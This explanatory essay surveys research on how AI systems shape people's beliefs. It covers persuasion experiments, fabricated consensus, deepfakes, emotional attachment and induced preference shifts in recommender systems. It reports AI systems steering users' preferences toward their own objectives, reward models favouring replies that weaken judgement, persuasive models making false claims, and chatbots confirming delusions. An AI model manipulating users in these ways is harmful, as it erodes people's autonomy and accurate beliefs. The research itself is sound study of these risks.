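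AI can also give people more claims than they can check. According to an expert reaction to recent persuasion experiments, published by Science Media Centre Spain, AI's influence comes mainly from the density of information in its answers, and the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. If a chatbot makes 20 factual claims in two minutes and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take an hour and 40 minutes. Most people will check two at most, so they will be weighing evidence they have taken nearly all on trust.

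### Selecting and summarising what people see

Nobody can read everything, so search engines, feeds and chatbots select a small part of what is available. People usually treat that part as a fair sample and draw conclusions from it about the world. Those conclusions influence what they search for next, and the system uses the new searches to make its next selection.

A summary can mislead without containing anything false. Imagine 40 equally good studies of a drug, of which 20 found a benefit and 20 found none. If a summary accurately describes eight of the first group and two of the second, its reader will reasonably conclude that the drug probably works. To discover the bias, the reader would have to look for the missing studies, which is the work they wanted the summary to save them.

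Repetition can make people more confident in a claim without giving them any evidence for it. Psychologists have found that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate later, which they call the illusory truth effect. A feed that keeps showing someone the same rumour can therefore make it more believable without that person ever reasoning about it.

AI can also suggest the words people use. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on experiments in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes, often without their noticing. This is likely because people who accept a suggested sentence begin to see it as their own opinion, and they have less reason to distrust an argument they seem to have written.

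### Fabricated evidence

AI can produce photographs, recordings, documents and eyewitness accounts of events that never happened. *Inter-Agent Influence* notes that a deceiver must be able to work out what the target can't verify independently and keep a false story consistent, neither of which honest persuasion requires. Software is well suited to keeping a story consistent because it can compare each new detail with everything it has already produced.

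AI could also mislead people by faking agreement. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could infiltrate online communities, imitate their members and fabricate consensus. A thousand strangers independently recommending a doctor is good evidence about the doctor, but if one system runs all thousand accounts, their recommendations are no better than a single one. Readers who can't see that the accounts are connected will still treat them as a thousand independent recommendations.

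Fakes also weaken genuine evidence. Suppose 50 politicians have been recorded taking bribes. If nobody can fake a recording, every recording shows a real bribe. But if forgers produce equally convincing recordings of 150 honest politicians, only 50 of the 200 recordings are genuine, and a citizen who can't tell them apart should think that any one of them is probably fake. A politician caught in a genuine recording can then truthfully point out that most of the recordings are fake, and escape punishment.

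The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". The liar doesn't have to make a fake or persuade anyone of a particular story, because general doubt is enough. That doubt is reasonable, and telling people to be more sceptical would make the problem worse. People need a way to tell which recordings are real, such as a trustworthy record of where each came from.

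### Modelling a person's fears and needs

An AI system that remembers its conversations can build a model of each user from what they ask and reveal. It can infer what they care about, choose messages to suit them, and use their responses to improve the model. An essay in the magazine Persuasion describes AI laboratories competing to collect information about their users' concerns, hopes and relationships, so that their chatbots will "get" users better than any rival can.

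Two people might each be wondering whether to renew an expensive training course. One is afraid of poverty and the other of falling behind old classmates. A system with data on these fears can show stories about redundancies to the first person and stories about promotions to the second, without telling either of them anything new about whether the course is any good.

A good teacher chooses examples to suit the pupil and help them understand the subject, so fitting a message to a person isn't manipulative in itself. The stories about redundancies and promotions, however, exploit a fear that has little to do with the quality of the course. They bypass the customer's reasoning to the extent that the decision is based on that fear, and a customer who learned why they had received them would probably object.

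*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a danger it calls preference laundering, in which a system gradually steers its user towards wants that suit the system's own objective, then satisfies those wants and appears to be doing what the user asked. *Tailored to you* (2026) also reports concern that personalised systems, which are supposed to adapt to people's preferences, shape those preferences over time.

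How much personalisation adds to ordinary argument is uncertain. According to the reaction from Science Media Centre Spain, most of AI's persuasive effect comes from density of information, not personalisation. Years of remembered conversation might reveal much more about a person than the few facts an experimenter can supply, but this is conjecture.

### Emotional attachment

A person who is fond of a chatbot may believe it for the same reason they would believe a friend. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Situating Vulnerability* how design encourages this fondness. The system talks about its own feelings, names and mirrors the user's emotions, remembers earlier conversations and presents its actions as care. Each feature may be harmless alone, but together they lead people to see the exchange as a human relationship.

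The influence then grows as the user confides more and the system's replies fit them better. Other people, who sometimes disagree or are tired or busy, start to seem like hard work by comparison. As the user spends less time with them, the chatbot becomes the main source of both comfort and advice. By then, disagreeing with it may feel like a threat to the relationship, regardless of who is right.

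Attachment to an AI bypasses reasoning earlier than a frightening message does, because it affects whom a person consults. Friends and relatives often provide an independent check on strange ideas. A user who has drifted away from them may reason as carefully as ever but have nobody to point out a mistake.

Xu and colleagues argue that the harm lies in this trajectory rather than in any one sentence. The same warm words may console one user and strengthen another's delusion. They therefore doubt that banning warm language would work, and they add that a cool, practical system could create the same dependence if it were always available. They also cite evidence that companion chatbots have supported isolated people and reduced some students' suicidal thoughts, so a ban would also do harm.

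### How a system can profit from changing its users

Any of these mechanisms can produce an induced preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. The system's designers needn't intend it. Suppose a news feed optimised only for clicks will have 100 sessions with a user. Balanced articles earn a click in 50 per cent of sessions. Provocative articles earn a click in only 40 per cent of the first ten sessions, but by then the user has acquired a taste for them, and they earn a click in 90 per cent of the remaining sessions.

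| Sessions counted | Expected clicks, balanced | Expected clicks, provocative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 85 |

A system that looks one session ahead compares 0.5 expected clicks for a balanced article with 0.4 for a provocative one. It serves balanced articles every time and gets an expected 50 clicks over 100 sessions. A system that looks 100 sessions ahead serves provocative articles, because the user's click rate on them rises to 0.9 after the first 10 sessions. It gets an expected 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.9 = 85 clicks. Changing the user produces more expected clicks for any system that looks at least 13 sessions ahead.

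This calculation doesn't refer to manipulation, or even to the user's mind. A program could find the better sequence by trial and error on many users without representing that people have preferences. The 85 clicks are genuine, and the user may well enjoy the articles. With their original taste, however, the user would click on provocative articles only 40 per cent of the time, so by that standard 100 sessions of them are worth 40 clicks, compared with 50 for balanced ones.

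*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning program will change its users to improve its score. A program that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. If changing users would raise the score, the program has an incentive to change them. The incentive is hidden if the program's way of learning never leads it to act on that incentive, and revealed if it would with enough training. For the click predictor, looking only one session ahead hides the incentive.

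They tested this with two simple tasks. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. In the other task, a selfish move gains half a point now and loses a whole point next round. A program meant to maximize only its current score should always make the selfish move. In both tasks, the program fails if it gives up something now for a later gain, because a feed would have to make the same trade to keep going through ten poor sessions.

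Ordinary short-sighted programs almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many programs at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to invest in the future scored better and were copied, so the group often failed even though each program learned only from immediate results. One common learning method also failed in three out of five runs without the outer loop.

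In a toy simulation of a news service, the outer loop made predictions more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. This shows that a different training method can increase the change in users' interests while the official goal, accurate prediction, stays the same. The experiment can't show that real news feeds change people, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic.

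Even a careful company could run into this problem. Suppose each version of a feed predicts only the next click, but every month the company keeps whichever version held users' attention best. The monthly choice could act as an outer loop and favour versions that change people, although no engineer asked for that. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tasks but not in the news service.

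### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to measure the change before a company releases a system. In their model, a user's preferences at a given time are a list of numbers, u, and each item of content is another list, x. Engagement is

u · x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + ...

It is high when the item matches the user's tastes and negative when the item goes against them. The user's preferences may change slightly after each choice, which can affect how well the next item matches them.

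Standard engagement scores always judge users' choices by their latest preferences. A recommender system that entirely replaced someone's tastes would still score well if the new tastes matched its content. Carroll and colleagues therefore scored the same choices against two other standards: the preferences users had at the start, and those they would have developed with a random feed. They tested this on simulated users, who partly adapted their tastes to the content they expected to see.

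| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | -0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | -1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scored highest on ordinary engagement and lowest on the other two measures. It had moved users with similar initial tastes into one narrow range of tastes, where their choices were easier to predict. The short-sighted system pushed them the same way, though less strongly, so planning only one step ahead reduces the problem without removing it. The system in the last column also had to score well on the other two measures. It did much better on them, but its engagement was about 30 per cent lower than the unrestricted long-horizon system's, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

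Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. They note that real users are more complicated and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful preference change happens in practice. The simulation shows that the incentive can cause such change, and that the change would not be visible in ordinary engagement figures.

Initial preferences and random feeds are both imperfect standards for judging a system's influence. People discover jazz, lose interest in horror films and change their politics for good reasons, and a system that scored everything by their initial preferences would work against such changes. A random feed allows some change, but it hardly reflects how a person would freely choose to develop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes comparing a person's preferences with the path they would have taken under some baseline system, and capping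 both the total divergence and the largest shift in any single step. This would allow slow change, though someone still has to choose the baseline and the caps.

The problem extends to chatbots, which developers train on people's ratings of their answers. Krueger and colleagues note that a system could get better ratings by making people easier to please. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that the models used to score answers during training sometimes have a slight preference for replies that could weaken a user's judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that the incentive to manipulate people depends on how easily a system can influence them. A system's reward usually depends on what people do, so one that can easily change them will often have a reason to. More capable AI could therefore have a stronger incentive to manipulate people even if its goal never changed.

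### Language, culture and a widening gap in understanding

In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI's command of language could let it reshape human culture. He wrote that money, laws, gods and human rights exist only because people tell and believe stories about them. An AI that can produce language better than most people could therefore influence the basis of every human culture, even without consciousness or a body. Harari thought it might imitate human culture at first and later create its own, so that people would understand the world through stories written by a non-human intelligence.

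Institutions depend on shared belief. AI can write stories, laws and scriptures, but writing a law doesn't make anyone obey it. A constitution has force because judges, police officers and citizens expect each other to follow it. Similarly, a new currency is useless in shops that won't accept it, however good the story told about it. Each person has a reason to keep believing what everyone else believes, which protects institutions against even very persuasive text.

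Fabricated consensus could turn this protection into a weakness. If thousands of artificial customers appear to be withdrawing their money from a bank, real customers have good reason to do the same, even if they trust the bank. Harari's argument is therefore more convincing for AI that can change what people think others believe than for AI that merely writes well.

In a June 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued that AI's understanding of people is growing while people's understanding of AI shrinks. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they gave three reasons. AI systems increasingly design other AI systems in cycles too fast for people to follow. AI agents also communicate with each other, perhaps in ways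 that drift away from human language. And agents that accompany people for long periods can learn people's preferences as well as "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging".

In *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, Pettersen (2026) adds that the editorial links this knowledge to what companies reward. Systems tuned for engagement or approval may remove friction and gradually weaken people's curiosity and scepticism. Horvitz and West also fear that people will slowly lose interest in understanding and guiding AI. If that happens, people might stop checking it while they still can.

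An imbalance of knowledge doesn't give control as long as people can get a second opinion. The editorial's point about AI designing AI is more worrying because it links recursive self-improvement to influence over people. If each generation of systems is harder to understand than the last, outsiders will find it harder to tell what a system has learned about its users and how it uses that knowledge.

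Horvitz and West want AI systems that help to build other systems to produce explanations people can examine. They don't think people must understand every parameter, and they argue that even partial understanding can reveal a risk before it is too late to undo. In the case of the news feed, an engineer who knew only that it was maximising clicks over 100 sessions could foresee that it might get more clicks by changing its readers.

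## How persuasive is AI in controlled experiments?

AI can change what people think by arguing with them in conversation, tailoring messages to them or suggesting sentences as they write. Since 2024, researchers have measured these changes in more than 100,000 people, mostly in Britain and the United States.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with building more nuclear power stations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 45. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the power stations. The other half, the control group, talk to a chatbot about gardening. Everyone then rates their agreement again. If the first group now averages 55 and the control group 47, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points.

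Without the control group, a researcher would credit the chatbot with all 10 points, although 2 of them would have appeared anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so the difference between them is probably due to either the chatbot or chance. A confidence interval shows how much chance could have distorted the estimate. Many researchers also preregister their experiments by publishing their plan before collecting data, so they can't pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

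An average effect of 8 points might mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest not at all. It doesn't measure how many votes changed, since someone who moves from 20 to 28 is still an opponent. Other experiments count how many people support a policy or sign a petition. Their results aren't directly comparable with these, because a percentage point there means one person in a hundred.

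### AI against expert persuaders

The hardest test so far compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, published the first results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

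Three of the experiments were about opinions on ten British policy questions. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner, typically for 14 minutes, and didn't know whether the partner was a person or one of six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The best lay people were chosen through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers, who seek support for causes for a living, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The top performer in each expert group won £1,000.

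| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also did better on each of the ten questions. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. The best individual human persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments.

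For the second experiment, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95 per cent confidence interval -0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have improved.

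Limiting the AI's message length and speed made far more difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed as the debaters, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6.

So AI seems to have won by giving people more to read, rather than by finding arguments that champion debaters had missed. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who want to persuade the public have no reason to slow the AI down, and even the slowed version tied with coached experts. But the chat system may have exaggerated AI's lead. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign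 worker could prepare good paragraphs in advance and paste them in.

Most of the effect faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect in those conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's remaining effect was small, about 14 per cent of its immediate effect, but it came from a single conversation that most people had probably forgotten.

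### What makes a model more persuasive?

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of making AI persuasive. The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the participant.

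In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues added baselines that make the gains easier to judge. The table combines both versions.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
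| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 6.1 to 6.9 |

The figure for computing power is an average trend across all the models. Among commercial models, which companies had trained further in different and undisclosed ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, although both are thought to be much larger. A company's changes to a model after its main training can therefore affect persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, which adds 3.2 points on the average trend.

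The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations brought no clear gain. Since many small open models run on a laptop, a group with little money could build a strong persuader without relying on a company that might refuse to help.

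In the British study, personalisation never added more than a point, whether the model received the personal information in its instructions or through training. The most detailed version used nine facts such as age, sex and party, along with the person's opinion and their reasons for it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Both experiments are fair tests of the targeting that campaigns already do with facts like these, but neither covers an assistant that remembers years of conversation.

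Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from conversation, whereas the British study found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message. The British result deserves more weight because it comes from a much larger project and appeared with two models.

One month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained. In the study of expert persuaders, 14 per cent remained, but after a much longer wait. The two results suggest that most of the change disappears early and the rest fades slowly. However, the studies used different models and issues, and nobody has yet measured the whole decline in one group of people.

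### Many claims, true or false

Both British studies point to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, as the main reason for AI's success. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between all the versions tested. In the later study, AI normally made about 37 claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. After they adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no statistically clear advantage over people.

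This evidence is good but not decisive, because the slowed AI also wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting, and either could have made it less convincing. However, participants marked it down most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and only about half as much for how well it understood them or how pleasant it was to talk to. This pattern is what one would expect if the missing information caused the drop in persuasiveness.

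Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that telling a model to use facts and evidence doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. The 2025 study's instruction to do so changed most models' persuasiveness only slightly, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Replies with a higher density of information were less accurate. In the 2025 study, fact-checking found that 81 per cent of 466,769 claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. Picking the most persuasive replies also reduced the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

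The falsehoods don't seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of the 2025 study, likewise said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. A model may make false claims because it runs out of true ones when it has to produce 25 for one side of an argument.

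People don't notice when the model makes false claims. In the study of expert persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up, and false claims made them feel as well informed as true ones. People can't be relied on to filter out the errors, so accuracy depends on whoever trains and instructs the model.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that a flow of facts can also correct false beliefs in conspiracy theories, and they followed up after two months. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can be effective at convincing people to believe such theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both results.

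*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* extends this work to economics. In its experiment, ChatGPT had three rounds to talk people out of beliefs that academic economists reject, and was told to be persuasive without inventing evidence. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Suspicion therefore offers some protection against AI persuasion, but it also makes people less likely to accept accurate corrections.

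### Campaign advertisements and voters

Political campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, so the practical test is whether AI persuades people better than campaigns' existing methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. In an experiment with 5,267 people, the two were equally persuasive.

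Newer models did better. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues tested how well four of them could raise support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that American states charge their own residents. A video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and AI raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, AI shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment. A seven-turn conversation also takes much longer than a one-minute video, so AI may be no more persuasive per minute.

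Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about a single policy. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Rand and colleagues before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned 2,306 American citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The chatbots only slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported their candidate, and had more effect on people who opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

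Participants' views shifted even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. A company could therefore give chatbots on both sides that same instruction and still spread more falsehoods for one side.

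### From opinion to action

A changed opinion matters less if the person never acts on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether people signed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

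The versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, the instruction to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. With only 15 versions in one comparison and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

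The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. AI got these supporters to act on a view they already held. An experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this effect, which may matter a good deal in politics, where campaigns spend much of their effort getting their own supporters to vote.

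The last of the four experiments on expert persuaders also measured behavior. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

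The estimated gap of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The "three times" figure is much less precise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers might also have done better face to face, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than signing up for a monthly payment. When the researchers gave participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

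### Words that people write themselves

In every experiment so far, the AI argued against participants. A writing assistant that completes people's sentences doesn't look like an opponent. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that most participants in an early experiment with a biased assistant didn't notice the bias.

Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, who had worked on that experiment, and his colleague Sterling Williams-Ceci later led two larger ones with 2,582 people. According to *Sneaky* in Science News Explores, participants wrote short essays on social issues, such as whether schools should use standardised tests. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found, from a survey after the task, that these participants' own attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position.

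Simply reading arguments for that position had less effect, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The shift appeared across political topics and among people of all leanings. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift.

In the economics experiment, by contrast, people discounted an AI that they thought was biased. Suggested sentences may escape this distrust because they feel like the writer's own. If so, labels and warnings, the easiest remedies to introduce, would be least effective against the kinds of influence that people are least likely to notice.

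### From the laboratory to a whole population

Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Most people would close the window, so the effect on a country is much smaller than the effect on a participant. The following figures are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose that AI shifts opinion by 10 points, that 5 per cent of the population would hold the conversation, and that 40 per cent of the shift persists. The average opinion in the whole population then moves by

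10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points

The 10 points and the 40 per cent are close to the results of the 2025 study after one month. The 5 per cent is a guess, and the result depends on it as much as on the other two figures. If the 40 per cent is replaced with the later finding that only 14 per cent of the shift remains after many months, the result falls to 0.07 points. If a rival campaign used an equally good AI, some of that effect would cancel out.

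AI assistants in daily use would change the guess about reach most. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid to. But they mostly ask about things other than politics, and companies don't normally instruct an assistant to win a political argument, so the shift per person would probably be smaller. The table shows how these changes offset each other. The shares that last are rounded from the experiments, and all the other figures are invented.

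| Case | Shift (points) | Population reached | Share that lasts | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, after a month | 10 | 5% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Campaign chatbot, after many months | 10 | 5% | 14% | 0.07 |
| Popular assistant with a slight slant | 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Popular assistant that argues hard | 10 | 50% | 40% | 2 |

A slight slant in a popular assistant therefore shifts the population's views as much as a chatbot built for a campaign, and it would be harder to spot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary chatbots can shift people's political views even without instructions to persuade.

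The calculation leaves out the repetition that comes with daily use. Suppose an assistant shifts its user's view by 1 point every month. If only 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives each month, the total never exceeds about 1.7 points. If instead 14 per cent of each shift is permanent and the shifts add up, the user would move by about 8 points in five years. No experiment has yet tested which assumption is closer to the truth, because participants didn't discuss the same issue with AI month after month.

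People may also trust an assistant that has helped them for years more than they trust a stranger on a survey site, and all the persuaders in these experiments were strangers. However, a regular user has had time to notice the assistant's mistakes, which may reduce that trust.

### Is there a ceiling?

The experiments show diminishing returns but no ceiling. One chatbot model was about as persuasive as campaign videos, and models released a few months later were more persuasive. In the 2025 study, researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, with nearly 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. An opponent who began at 20 would end up at about 46, just short of neutral.

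At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, raising the effect from 10.6 points to 20 with larger models alone would take about 800,000 times as much. Better training after the main run looks more promising, since a single update to GPT-4o brought more than twice the gain of a tenfold increase in computing power.

Adding more information to a conversation will also eventually stop making it more persuasive. Going from about 12 claims to 37 increased persuasion by roughly 4 points. If each tripling adds the same amount, another 4 points would take about 110 claims. AI already writes about 1,800 words in a typical six-turn conversation, which takes seven or eight minutes to read. Three times as much would take more than 20 minutes, and few people would read to the end. More intelligence wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from how fast people read. But the limit applies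 only to persuasion by volume, and a system that could tell which few facts would change a particular person's mind could leave out the rest.

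## What does everyday use of AI do to people's beliefs and decisions?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the topic and told the AI which side to argue, but people using AI in everyday life bring their own problems, and many hope it will agree with them or tell them what to do. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, was the first large-scale attempt to measure how such conversations might affect people's beliefs, values and actions.

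### What situational disempowerment means

The researchers consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might give them the right facts but pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, which they care about more. Or they might know the facts and want to save the forest, but send an AI-written public comment that misstates their position.

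The definition concerns what happens in a particular situation, not a person's abilities. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS isn't disempowered, and neither is a patient who follows a doctor's advice, provided the patient understands the illness and the treatment fits their values. Situational disempowerment is also much weaker than control, because a person who believes something false today may learn the truth tomorrow.

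A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated the potential for each of three kinds of disempowerment as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI supports questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
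| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

The last two kinds depend largely on how much the user defers to the AI. A person who always asks the AI for moral advice would still count as having severe potential even if the advice were always good, so these ratings measure exposure to a risk rather than harm.

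### How often severe cases occur

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. AI models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest.

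Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three kinds, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each appeared at a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, was more common than any of these, at about one conversation in 300.

A small percentage can still be a large number. As an illustration, suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the same rate applies:

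100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

This is not an estimate for any real product, because other chatbots behave differently and attract different users. It also counts conversations rather than people, so the 76,000 conversations could involve 76,000 people or a much smaller group who come back several times a day.

The rate is also uncertain. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but that standard counts it as agreement when the model rates a moderate case as severe. Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the model wrongly marked one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, about 500 of the 760 conversations it flagged per million would be false alarms. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

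They also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who act on bad advice may never tell the chatbot.

### Personal questions carry most of the risk

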